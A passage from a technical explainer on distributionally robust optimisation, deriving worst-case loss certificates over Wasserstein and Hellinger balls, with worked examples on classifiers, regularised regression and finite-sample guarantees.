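For a fixed multiplier $\gamma$, the bound is a straight line in $r$ with slope $\gamma$. The worst-case risk is a curve that lies below all these lines and touches each of them once. The best $\gamma$ at a given radius is therefore the slope of the curve there, which is the extra worst-case loss per unit increase in $r$. Raising $r$ from 0.04 to 0.041 raises the worst-case risk by about 0.006.

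### When the best price gives the exact answer

Zhang and colleagues prove the other half of the theorem by using the concavity of the worst-case risk $V(r)$ in the radius $r$. If two distributions can be reached with transport costs of at most $r_1$ and $r_2$, their equal mixture can be reached with a transport cost of at most the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$, and its expected loss is the average of theirs. The two distributions can be chosen so that their expected losses are arbitrarily close to $V(r_1)$ and $V(r_2)$. So $V$ at the midpoint is at least the average of $V(r_1)$ and $V(r_2)$, and $V$ is concave. At every positive radius, there is therefore a straight line that touches the graph of $V$ and never falls below it.

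It remains to check that these lines are the bounds from the duality formula. Among the lines of slope $\gamma$ that stay above the curve, the lowest has the intercept

$$\sup_{r\ge0}\{V(r)-\gamma r\} = \sup_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(Z')-\gamma c(Z,Z')],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all couplings that start from $P$, whatever they cost. With no budget to respect, the adversary can choose the best destination for each starting point separately, and the average result is $\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\gamma(Z)]$.

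Choosing a destination for every starting point at once requires a technical condition that rules out choices so irregular that their average is undefined. Zhang and colleagues show that the formula holds at every positive radius if and only if this condition holds for every positive value of the dual multiplier. The condition holds for ordinary Euclidean data and any loss whose expectation is well defined.

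Earlier proofs needed more assumptions. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) studied the first-order Wasserstein distance, using a finite sample as the reference. They assumed that the data space is closed and convex and that the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Their finite convex programmes for the worst-case loss depend on these assumptions, and become linear programmes for piecewise linear losses and suitable norms.

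Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, allowed any reference distribution, even one over random paths in time. They required the loss to be upper semicontinuous, so that it takes the higher value at a jump, and the transport cost to be lower semicontinuous, so that it takes the lower value. A few days after that paper was posted, Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, independently published a similar theorem for costs of the form $d^p$. Their proof constructs distributions inside the ball whose expected losses approach the dual value.

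The dual formula can differ from the worst-case risk at radius zero. Suppose all the data are at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The worst-case risk is 0 at radius zero and 1 at any positive radius, but the dual formula gives 1 even at radius zero. This is harmless for a certificate because the formula overestimates the risk.

A more serious problem is that the worst-case loss can be infinite when the loss grows faster than the transport cost. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the example of squared loss with a first-order ball of radius $\varepsilon$ and all the data at 0. The adversary moves a share $\varepsilon/M$ of the mass to the point $M$. The average distance moved is $\varepsilon$, so the new distribution is still in the ball, but the expected loss is $(\varepsilon/M)\times M^2 = \varepsilon M$, which grows without bound as $M$ increases. The duality formula still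 holds, with both sides infinite.

Gao and Kleywegt express the condition through a growth rate $\kappa$, the limiting ratio of the increase in loss to the transport cost as the destination moves far away. If the dual multiplier on transport cost is below $\kappa$, the adversary can increase the penalised loss without limit by moving mass farther, so a useful multiplier must be at least $\kappa$. For squared loss, $\kappa$ is 1 with squared cost and infinite with first-order cost. Gao and Kleywegt advise choosing an order high enough to make $\kappa$ finite.

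### The penalised certificate

For a neural network, $\gamma$ is easy to find but $\varphi_\gamma$ is hard to compute. A poor choice of $\gamma$ only loosens the bound. If the search over $z$ stops at a local maximum that is not global, however, the computed value of $\varphi_\gamma$ is too small and the bound may not hold.

Sinha and colleagues deal with this by keeping the penalty coefficient $\gamma$ large. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most $L'$ per unit of movement in $z$, and the penalty is $\gamma\|z-z_0\|^2$. The loss has curvature of at most $L'$, and subtracting the penalty reduces it by $2\gamma$. If $\gamma$ exceeds $L'/2$, the difference $\ell(z) - \gamma\|z-z_0\|^2$ therefore has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. The smoothness assumption rules out ReLU networks, whose gradients jump, but smooth alternatives to the ReLU exist.

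The price then comes first and the radius follows from it. Choose $\gamma$, move each data point to its peak, and let $r_\gamma$ be the average cost of those moves. The moved data form a distribution inside the ball of radius $r_\gamma$, and its expected loss is exactly $\gamma r_\gamma + \mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\gamma(Z)]$. The upper bound is attained, so the certificate is exact at $r_\gamma$. At any other radius $r$, the same $\gamma$ still certifies $\gamma r + \mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\gamma(Z)]$, which requires no new search. (The training algorithm in the same paper minimises $\varphi_\gamma$ over the model's parameters.)

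Large values of the penalty $\gamma$ correspond to small radii, so the method gives reliable certificates only for small to moderate shifts. Even then, the condition that makes the search problem single-peaked may fail for some of the data. Sinha and colleagues report that the problem was single-peaked for 98% of the training images in their MNIST experiment, so hill-climbing had no guarantee for the other 2%. On synthetic data, their certificate almost matched the worst-case test loss near $r_\gamma$. That comparison left out the allowance for sampling error, so it shows only how tight the duality bound is and doesn't establish the tightness of a full finite-sample guarantee.

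### The Lipschitz bound

With first-order cost there is often a price that makes the inner search unnecessary. Suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, so that $\ell(z) \le \ell(z_0) + L\,d(z_0,z)$ for all pairs of points. At the price $\gamma = L$, no move pays for itself. The adversary leaves every point where it is, $\varphi_L(z_0) = \ell(z_0)$, and the bound becomes

$$\sup_{W_1(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] + L\varepsilon.$$

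A model with an average loss of 0.3 and a Lipschitz constant of 2 has a worst-case risk of at most 0.5 at radius 0.1.

The bound is exact if the loss keeps rising at the full rate $L$ over arbitrarily long distances in some direction. Then any $\gamma$ below $L$ gives an infinite bound, and raising $\gamma$ above $L$ only increases the term $\gamma\varepsilon$, so the minimum is at $\gamma = L$. Every convex loss on all of Euclidean space meets this condition if $L$ is its smallest valid Lipschitz constant.

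In an example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, the worst-case risk equals the Lipschitz bound even though the loss is flat around the data. All the data sit at 0, and the loss is $\max(0, z-1)$, so moving the data slightly leaves the loss at 0. The worst-case risk at radius $\varepsilon$ is still $\varepsilon$, because the adversary can move a share $1/k$ of the data to the point $\varepsilon k$. For large $k$, the expected loss is then $(\varepsilon k - 1)/k = \varepsilon - 1/k$, which approaches $\varepsilon$ as $k$ grows. No distribution in the ball reaches $\varepsilon$.

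A bounded data space prevents such moves and can make the Lipschitz bound loose. If data in this example can only lie between 0 and 2, the adversary's best option is to move mass from 0 to 2, which raises the loss by 1 over a distance of 2. The worst-case risk is then $\varepsilon/2$ (for $\varepsilon$ up to 2), half of what the Lipschitz bound gives. The duality formula gives this value at $\gamma = 1/2$. Image data are also bounded, because pixel values have a fixed range. For a neural network, the Lipschitz constant is also hard to compute, and the available upper bounds on it can be far too large.

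### Regularised regression as a worst-case problem

In regression, modellers often minimise the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, to reduce overfitting. For several common models, calculating the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball produces exactly this penalty.

Take logistic regression, where an input $x$ has a label $y$ of 1 or −1 and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-y\,\theta^\top x})$. Give every change of label an infinite cost, so that the adversary can only move inputs. The loss rises by at most 1 for each unit by which $y\,\theta^\top x$ falls, and the rate approaches 1 for badly misclassified points. Moving $x$ by one unit can change $\theta^\top x$ by at most $\|\theta\|_*$, the dual of the norm that measures the movement. The Lipschitz constant is therefore $\|\theta\|_*$, and since the loss is convex, the bound is exact:

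$$\sup_{W_1(\hat P_n,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\big(1+e^{-y_i\theta^\top x_i}\big) + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_*,$$

where $\hat P_n$ is the empirical distribution of the sample. The radius of the ball is the strength of the penalty.

The choice of distance determines the penalty. If Euclidean distance measures the movement, the dual norm is also Euclidean, and the penalty for coefficients (3, −4) is 5ε. If the distance is the largest change in any one input variable, the adversary can shift all the variables at once, so the dual norm is the sum of absolute values and the penalty is 7ε. The Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, uses this second penalty.

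Linear regression with absolute error works the same way, with $|y-\theta^\top x|$ as the loss. Squared error needs at least a second-order ball, because its worst case over a first-order ball is infinite. Moving $x$ by one unit changes the residual $y - \theta^\top x$ by at most $\|\theta\|_*$. The adversary's problem is then the earlier one with loss $z^2$, with the residual in place of $z$ and $\|\theta\|_*\sqrt r$ in place of $\sqrt r$. The worst-case risk is

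$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i (y_i-\theta^\top x_i)^2} + \sqrt r\,\|\theta\|_*\Big)^2.$$

Minimising this is the same as minimising the expression inside the outer brackets. When the dual norm is the sum of absolute values, this gives the square-root Lasso, which statisticians like because they can set its penalty without knowing how noisy the data are. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, credit the equivalence to Jose Blanchet and co-authors, and prove that the penalty can be set without knowing the noise level for every order from 2 to infinity.

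Fitting a logistic regression with a norm penalty therefore solves a distributionally robust problem. Kuhn and colleagues see such results as a theoretical explanation of why regularisation works so well in practice. This equivalence depends on the model being linear in its inputs. For a general neural network, the average loss plus the Lipschitz constant times the radius is only an upper bound on the worst-case risk, so a network that minimises the bound need not minimise the risk itself.

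### Average and per-input budgets

An average budget lets the adversary spend its whole allowance on a few data points, as with the 100 slides earlier, but higher orders of the distance make long moves more expensive. In the limit, the distance of order infinity is the length of the longest move in the plan, with the plan chosen to make that as short as possible. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for continuous costs and ordinary data spaces, the worst-case risk over a ball of this kind with radius $\delta$ is

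$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{z:\,d(Z,z)\le\delta}\ell(z)\Big].$$

In an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$, each data point can move by up to $\delta$ regardless of how far the others move, so the worst-case loss can be calculated without a Lagrange multiplier. Adversarial training, the usual defence against adversarial examples, tries to minimise this loss.

The difference can be large. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on the reference distribution, the distances from the data points to its decision boundary are uniform between 0 and 1, and a point on the boundary counts as an error. If the adversary may move every input by up to 0.02, it can move only the 2% of points within 0.02 of the boundary onto it, so the error rate rises to 2%.

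Now let 0.02 be the limit on the average distance instead. The adversary moves only the points nearest the boundary. Moving the nearest share $s$ of the points to the boundary gives an average distance, taken over all points, of $\int_0^s u\,du = s^2/2$. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives $s = 0.2$, an error rate of 20%.

The duality formula gives the same answer. Moving a point at distance $u$ from the boundary into the error region raises the loss by 1 and incurs a penalty of $\gamma u$, so $\varphi_\gamma = \max(0, 1-\gamma u)$. For $\gamma \ge 1$ its average is $1/(2\gamma)$. The bound $0.02\gamma + 1/(2\gamma)$ is smallest at $\gamma = 5$, where both terms are 0.1 and their sum is 0.2. Blanchet and Murthy prove that, for continuous data in general, the worst-case error rate is the share of the reference distribution within a transport cost of $1/\gamma$ of the error region, where $\gamma$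 is the value that minimises the bound. Here an average budget of 0.02 gives the same worst-case error rate as a per-input budget of 0.2.

For orders in between, the same calculation with $u^p$ in place of $u$ gives these error rates at radius 0.02:

| Order of the distance | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error rate | 20% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 2% |

The gap comes from the points close to the boundary. If every point were at least 0.5 away from it, a per-input budget of 0.02 would cause no errors, and an average budget of 0.02 would allow at most 0.02/0.5 = 4% of the data to be moved to the boundary.

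With a finite sample, the adversary may have to split a data point. For example, with four points at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 from the boundary and an average budget of 0.1, or 0.4 in total, moving the two nearest points uses 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is enough to move a fifth of the mass of the point at 0.5, so the worst-case error rate is 2.2/4 = 55%. The dual bound at $\gamma = 2$ is 0.2 + (0.8 + 0.6)/4, also 55%. Gao and Kleywegt show that, for any sample of $n$ points, whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that sends each data point to a single destination, except for at most one point that it splits between two.

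For linear regression with squared error, Stefansson and colleagues describe every order from 2 upwards in one formula. The adversary gives data point $i$ a budget $t_i$, subject to a limit on the average of $t_i^p$, and the worst-case risk is

$$\sup_{t_i\ge0,\ \frac1n\sum_i t_i^p\le\delta^p}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i-\theta^\top x_i| + t_i\|\theta\|_*\big)^2.$$

Suppose two data points have residuals 1 and 0, $\|\theta\|_*$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.2. The ordinary average squared loss is 0.5. At order infinity, each point gets a budget of 0.2, so the worst-case risk is (1.2² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.74. At order 2, the adversary moves only the point the model already fits badly, which raises that point's budget to 0.28 and the worst-case risk to 0.82.

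A higher order gives a smaller ball at the same radius. Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that a ball of order 2 or more around a finite sample contains no distribution with infinite variance, however large its radius. A ball of order infinity contains only distributions that stay within the radius of the observed points. Someone worried about rare extreme values that the sample doesn't include, such as a market crash, may therefore need order 1, which requires a loss that grows no faster than distance.

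## How is the worst-case loss over a Hellinger ball calculated?

In a Hellinger ball, the adversary reweights data points instead of moving them, and it can add a small share of data that never occur under the reference distribution. The worst-case loss depends on the largest possible loss and on how the loss is distributed under the reference distribution.

Weber and colleagues bound the worst-case loss over a Hellinger ball by treating distributions as vectors. They adapted the idea from quantum chemistry, where similar inequalities bound the expected values of physical measurements.

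### Distributions as unit vectors

Take the square root of a density, $\psi_P = \sqrt p$, and think of it as a vector with one coordinate for every possible data point. The inner product of two such vectors is the integral of their product. Then

$$\langle\psi_P,\psi_P\rangle = \int p = 1,\qquad \langle\psi_P,\psi_Q\rangle = \int\sqrt{pq} = 1-H^2(P,Q).$$

Every distribution becomes a vector of length 1. The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so a Hellinger distance is an angle in disguise. For the two hospitals, the inner product was 0.845, which makes the angle 32°. Distributions with no overlap are at 90°. The Hellinger ball of radius ρ contains every distribution whose vector lies within an angle $\phi$ of $\psi_P$, where

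$$\cos\phi = 1-\rho^2,\qquad \sin\phi = \rho\sqrt{2-\rho^2}.$$

The expected value of any bounded function $g$ is also an inner product, $\mathbb{E}_Q[g] = \langle\psi_Q, g\,\psi_Q\rangle$, where $g\,\psi_Q$ is the vector $\psi_Q$ with each coordinate multiplied by the value of $g$ at that coordinate.

### The Gram-matrix bound

Suppose the loss $\ell$ always lies between 0 and $M$, and let μ and σ be its mean and standard deviation under $P$. Let $g = M-\ell$, which has mean $m = M-\mu$ and standard deviation σ under $P$. An upper bound on the expected loss under $Q$ is equivalent to a lower bound on $\mathbb{E}_Q[g]$.

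Take a $Q$ at angle $\phi$ from $P$ and write down all the inner products between the three vectors $\psi_Q$, $\psi_P$ and $g\,\psi_P$. This table is their Gram matrix:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cos\phi & x\\ \cos\phi & 1 & m\\ x & m & m^2+\sigma^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad x = \int g\sqrt{pq}.$$

Only $x$ is unknown. The determinant of a Gram matrix is the squared volume of the slanted box that the vectors span, so it cannot be negative. Multiplying it out gives

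$$\det G = \sigma^2\sin^2\phi-(x-m\cos\phi)^2 \ge 0,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad x \ge m\cos\phi-\sigma\sin\phi.$$

The quantity $x$ mixes $P$ and $Q$, and one more step turns it into an expectation under $Q$ alone. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $x^2 \le \mathbb{E}_P[g]\,\mathbb{E}_Q[g] = m\,\mathbb{E}_Q[g]$. If the lower limit on $x$ is not negative, squaring it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; M-\frac{(m\cos\phi-\sigma\sin\phi)^2}{m}.$$

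The right side grows with the angle, so its value at the edge of the ball covers the inside too. Substituting for $\phi$ and $m$ produces the theorem in the form that Weber and colleagues give it:

$$\sup_{H(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \mu+2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\;\sigma+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)\Big[M-\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{M-\mu}\Big].$$

The theorem requires

$$\rho^2 \le 1-\Big[1+\frac{(M-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\Big]^{-1/2},$$

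which is the condition that $m\cos\phi$ is at least $\sigma\sin\phi$. At the largest permitted radius the bound equals $M$, and beyond it the only available statement is that the loss never exceeds $M$. At radius zero the bound equals μ, so it has no built-in slack when there is no shift.

Replacing $M-\ell$ with $\ell$ in the same argument gives a lower bound on the expected loss, $(\mu\cos\phi-\sigma\sin\phi)^2/\mu$, provided that $\mu\cos\phi-\sigma\sin\phi\ge 0$. This bound is needed for scores where higher is better, such as accuracy or AUC.

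### For error rates the bound is exact

When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $M$ is 1, the mean is the error rate $e$, and the variance is $e(1-e)$. The bound then simplifies to

$$\big(\sqrt e\,\cos\phi+\sqrt{1-e}\,\sin\phi\big)^2.$$

If the error rate is written as $e = \sin^2\alpha$, the expression in brackets is $\sin(\alpha+\phi)$ and the bound is $\sin^2(\alpha+\phi)$. Geometrically, the worst shift adds its angle $\phi$ to the error rate's angle $\alpha$. For the slide classifier with 5% error, $\alpha$ is 12.9°. A radius of 0.1 adds 8.1°, which gives a bound of $\sin^2(21.0°)$, or 12.9%. A radius of 0.2 adds 16.3°, which gives a bound of 23.8%.

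| Error under $P$ | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 25.4% |
| 5% | 12.9% | 23.8% | 36.9% |
| 20% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 60.5% |

The condition on the radius becomes $\rho^2 \le 1-\sqrt e$, which means the two angles can add up to at most 90°. For the classifier with 5% error, the radius can be at most 0.88.

No better bound is possible when $e$ is above zero, because one can write down a distribution that reaches it. Let $e' = \sin^2(\alpha+\phi)$. Multiply the probability of every data point that the model gets wrong by $e'/e$, and that of every other point by $(1-e')/(1-e)$. The new error rate is $e'$, and the inner product with the old distribution is

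$$\sqrt{e\,e'}+\sqrt{(1-e)(1-e')} = \sin\alpha\sin(\alpha+\phi)+\cos\alpha\cos(\alpha+\phi) = \cos\phi,$$

so the Hellinger distance is exactly ρ. At a radius of 0.2, the 5% classifier's mistakes become 4.75 times as common, and its correct answers lose a fifth of their weight.

At hospital B's distance of 0.39, the worst-case distribution makes only the classifier's mistakes more common, by a factor of ten. Hospital B actually has six times as many dark slides, but the classifier gets 68% of dark slides right, so much of that shift adds no errors. This is why the certified bound of 50% is so far above B's actual error rate of 20%.

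For a classifier with no errors under $P$, the formula gives a worst-case error rate of $\sin^2\phi = \rho^2(2-\rho^2)$, or 2.0% at a radius of 0.1. Reweighting the reference data cannot produce errors where none exist, so the adversary has to add new data. It keeps a share $\cos^2\phi$ of the reference distribution and fills the rest with inputs that have probability zero under $P$ and that the model gets wrong. The distance to such a mixture is $H = \sqrt{1-\sqrt\gamma}$ with $\gamma = \cos^2\phi$, which is exactly ρ. The bound is therefore also exact here if such inputs exist. If the model gets every possible input outside the reference data right, the true worst case is zero.

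The worst case in the 0% row relies on data that never occur under $P$, but excluding such data helps very little. If the model errs on one input in a million, the worst case at radius 0.1 is still 2.0%, and reweighting alone attains it by making those inputs about 20,000 times as common. This is possible because the Hellinger distance can stay small even when rare events become much more frequent.

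### The exact value for other losses

For a loss with many possible values, the theory of f-divergences uses the whole distribution of the loss, not just its mean and variance. An f-divergence averages a convex function $f$ of the density ratio $t = q/p$, where $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(t) = (\sqrt t-1)^2$ gives $\int(\sqrt q-\sqrt p)^2 = 2H^2$, so a Hellinger ball of radius $\rho$ is an f-divergence ball of radius $2\rho^2$.

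As with the Wasserstein ball, the method replaces a constraint with a price. Here there are two constraints, because the adversary must stay within its budget and its new probabilities must still add up to 1. (A transport plan satisfies the second automatically, since it only moves mass around.) Let $\lambda \ge 0$ be the price of divergence and $\lambda_0$ the price of probability mass. At each data point, the adversary chooses the ratio $t$ that maximises

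$$t\,(\ell-\lambda_0)-\lambda f(t).$$

The maximum is $\lambda f^*\big((\ell-\lambda_0)/\lambda\big)$, where $f^*(s) = \sup_{t\ge0}\{st-f(t)\}$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. For the Hellinger case, write $u = \sqrt t$ and maximise $(s-1)u^2+2u-1$. The best $u$ is $1/(1-s)$, and

$$f^*(s) = \frac{s}{1-s}\quad\text{for } s<1,$$

with an infinite value otherwise. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for any positive radius and any $f$ that is continuous at 1, the worst-case risk equals the smallest total price. In the Hellinger case this is

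$$\min_{\lambda_0,\;\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\lambda_0+2\lambda\rho^2+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\lambda_0}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lambda_0+\lambda \ge \sup_z\ell(z).$$

One of the two minimisations has a closed form. Put $a = \lambda_0+\lambda$ and solve for the best λ. What remains is a search over a single number:

$$\sup_{H(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \min_{a\,\ge\,\sup\ell}\ \Big\{a-\frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{\mathbb{E}_P[1/(a-\ell)]}\Big\}.$$

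(If the minimum lies at the edge, $a = \sup\ell$, the formula takes its limiting value there.) It is easy to confirm that each $a$ above the largest possible loss gives a valid bound. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[a-\ell]\;\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\frac{1}{a-\ell}\Big] \ge \Big(\int\sqrt{pq}\Big)^2 \ge (1-\rho^2)^2,$$

and rearranging gives the expression in the braces. When reweighting alone attains the worst case, it multiplies the probability of each data point by a constant times $1/(a-\ell)^2$, so the weight rises smoothly with the loss.

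For a 0–1 loss, the dual gives the two-angle formula again. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, derived the worst-case probability of an event this way. Their decision-maker wants a policy that achieves a certain reward with a given probability under every distribution in the ball. This requires inverting the formula, by subtracting the angle of the shift from the angle of the permitted failure rate. In their example, the permitted failure rate is 10% and the Hellinger distance is about 0.07, so the policy must fail at most 4.8% of the time under the reference distribution. In a small test problem about an ageing machine, the policy without this protection never repaired the machine in the second-to-last state, while the Hellinger policy repaired it there with probability 0.28.

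### Where the Gram-matrix bound is loose

The derivation used two inequalities. Both hold with equality only if the loss takes at most two values under $P$, with $M$ as the higher of them (or if it is constant there, in which case only new data can raise it). Error rates have this form. For a loss that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the Gram-matrix bound is too high, and the gap widens with the radius:

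| Radius | Exact worst case | Gram-matrix bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.581 | 0.587 |
| 0.2 | 0.660 | 0.681 |
| 0.5 | 0.864 | 0.932 |

At a radius of 0.71 the Gram-matrix bound reaches 1 and is vacuous. The exact value there is 0.956, which is hardly more useful.

The Gram-matrix bound is the tightest possible using only μ, σ and $M$. For any mean and variance that a loss between 0 and $M$ can have, some two-valued loss has that mean and variance and $M$ as its higher value, and the bound is exact for that loss.

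The upper limit $M$ often matters more than the choice between the two formulas. Suppose the loss is uniform between 0 and 1 on the reference data but could be as high as 10 on inputs that never occur there. At a radius of 0.2, raising $M$ from 1 to 10 increases the exact worst case from 0.66 to 1.25 and the Gram-matrix bound from 0.68 to 1.40. Almost all of the increase comes from a few per cent of new data with a loss of 10. Kuhn and colleagues give a separate theorem for the restricted problem, in which the adversary may only reweight the reference data. The formula is the same, but $a$ only has to exceed the largest loss that occurs under $P$, so the worst case in this example is again 0.66. They note that much of the literature studies this restricted set. Unlike the bound of Weber and colleagues, results for the restricted set do not cover a hospital with a kind of slide that the first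 hospital never produced.

### Small shifts and the variance of the loss

For small radii, $\sin\phi$ is close to $\sqrt2\,\rho$ and $\cos\phi$ is close to 1. The Gram-matrix bound and the exact value then have the same leading terms:

$$\mu+2\sqrt2\,\rho\,\sigma+\text{terms of order }\rho^2.$$

The standard deviation appears because the change in expected loss is $\mathbb{E}_P[(t-1)(\ell-\mu)]$, which by Cauchy–Schwarz is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\sigma$. Here χ² is the χ²-divergence, the average of $(t-1)^2$ under $P$. Near $t = 1$, $(\sqrt t-1)^2$ is approximately $(t-1)^2/4$, so for small shifts χ² is about $8H^2$ and the bound is about $2\sqrt2\,\rho\,\sigma$. A small reweighting in proportion to $\ell-\mu$ attains this bound.

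The same approach works for every f-divergence with a smooth $f$, not just the Hellinger distance, because each is locally a scaled χ²-divergence. *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) bases its analysis of training penalties on this classical fact. For a small divergence radius $\eta$, the worst-case loss is therefore about $\mu+\sqrt{2\eta/f''(1)}\;\sigma$. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022), in *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*, state the expansion without the constant and credit it to several earlier papers, including Lam's from 2016.

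Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, work out the χ² case for a finite sample. If $n$ is the sample size and $R/n$ limits half the χ²-divergence, the worst-case average never exceeds

$$\text{mean}+\sqrt{\frac{2R\cdot\text{variance}}{n}}.$$

The worst-case loss equals this expression if and only if the reweighting that maximises the expected loss leaves every probability non-negative. This condition fails when the smallest loss in the sample lies more than $\sqrt{n/2R}$ standard deviations below the mean, because the formula would then give that observation a negative weight.

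Statisticians had already proposed penalising variance directly, because a model's average loss on a sample is less reliable when the loss varies a lot. But this penalty is hard to optimise, because the standard deviation of a loss usually isn't convex in the parameter, even when the loss is. In Duchi and Namkoong's example, the loss is $|\theta-X|$, with $X$ equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Its standard deviation has a local peak at θ = 0 and a dip on either side, so a descent algorithm may stop in the wrong place. The worst-case loss stays convex, because the expected loss is convex in θ for each fixed $Q$, and the supremum of convex functions is convex. Training against a small ball therefore penalises variance while keeping the problem convex. Neural networks don't get this advantage, because their loss is not convex in the parameters.

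Because the bound depends on the variance of the loss as well as its mean, it also shows which of two models with equal average loss is safer. Suppose both have a mean loss of 0.2 and an upper limit of 1. One has a loss of exactly 0.2 on every input, and the other has a loss of 1 on a fifth of inputs and 0 on the rest. At a radius of 0.1, the bound is 0.216 for the first and 0.324 for the second. With error rates, the variance $e(1-e)$ is determined by the error rate $e$, so the model with fewer errors always has the better certificate.

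The expansion is an approximation, so it should not serve as a certificate. For the 5% classifier it gives 5.6% at radius 0.01, which is correct to the first decimal. At radius 0.2 it gives 17.3%, but the true worst case is 23.8%. The 17.3% figure would be exact for a χ² ball of the corresponding size. The two balls differ because $(t-1)^2$ grows like $t^2$ for large ratios $t$, while $(\sqrt t-1)^2$ grows only like $t$. Making the mistakes 4.75 times as common therefore increases the χ² divergence far more than the Hellinger distance.

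These papers measure the same shift on several scales:

| Source | Quantity that the radius limits | Value at $H$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues | $H$ | 0.1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues; Iyengar and colleagues | $2H^2$ | 0.02 |
| Kuhn and colleagues (Cressie–Read divergence, β = ½) | $4H^2$ | 0.04 |
| Duchi and Namkoong | half of χ², about $4H^2$ for small shifts | about 0.04 |

*Distributionally Robust End-to-End Portfolio Construction* (2022) also uses $2H^2$ but calls it the Hellinger distance. Someone who read its radius of 0.02 as an $H$ of 0.02 would certify the 5% classifier at 6.3% instead of the correct 12.9%.

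### What the method needs

To compute the Gram-matrix bound, an auditor runs the model once on a labelled sample from the reference distribution and calculates the mean and variance of the losses. Because these are estimates of the true mean and variance, the auditor must also allow for sampling error. The auditor doesn't need the model's gradients, architecture or parameters, and so can certify a model that a vendor offers only through an online service. The bound also allows discontinuous losses, such as the 0–1 loss, which the Wasserstein certificate of Sinha and colleagues does not.

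The exact formula also works with a black-box model, but it uses the average of $1/(a-\ell)$ instead of the mean and variance. When the best $a$ is close to $M$, a few observations with large losses can dominate this average and make it hard to estimate.

The only real restriction is that the loss must have an upper limit, $M$. For a fixed μ and σ, each unit added to $M$ raises the bound by about $\rho^2(2-\rho^2)$, or 0.02 at a radius of 0.1. This contributes roughly 0.2 to the bound when $M = 10$ and roughly 20 when $M = 1{,}000$. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, has no upper limit because it grows indefinitely as the model assigns a smaller probability to the correct class. It therefore has no finite Hellinger certificate unless one caps it or can show that the model never assigns a probability below some floor. Weber and colleagues instead certify a loss based on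 the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also compares the predicted probabilities with the correct label but stays between 0 and 1.

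## What can be guaranteed from a finite sample?

The bounds for Wasserstein and Hellinger balls involve averages under the reference distribution $P$. An auditor at hospital A has only $n$ labelled slides, and their average loss may by chance be lower than the average over all the hospital's slides. A guarantee has to allow for this, and it can do so in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both involve a radius.

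### Sampling error and later shift

One approach centres the ball on the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$ and makes it large enough that, with high probability,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;\le\; \sup_{Q \text{ near } \hat P_n}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell].$$

The radius here accounts for sampling error. The guarantee applies to new slides from hospital A itself, and the radius can shrink towards zero as $n$ grows.

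The other approach centres the ball on $P$. Its radius is the size of the later shift that the auditor wants to cover, such as the move to hospital B, and has nothing to do with $n$. The sample serves only to estimate the worst case, and a separate term covers the error of that estimate:

$$\sup_{Q \text{ near } P}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \text{estimate from the sample} + \text{sampling term}.$$

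Suppose a theorem shows that the worst-case risk over a ball of radius 0.05 around the empirical distribution of 10,000 slides is an upper bound on the true risk. This does not by itself certify the model against a shift of 0.05, because sampling error may take up the whole radius, leaving none to cover the shift to hospital B.

### Why a Wasserstein ball has to be so wide to contain the truth

The most direct way to get the first kind of guarantee, used by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, is to make the ball large enough to contain $P$. The worst-case risk over the ball is then at least the true risk. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this holds for every model at once, however complicated the models are. The drawback is the large radius this requires.

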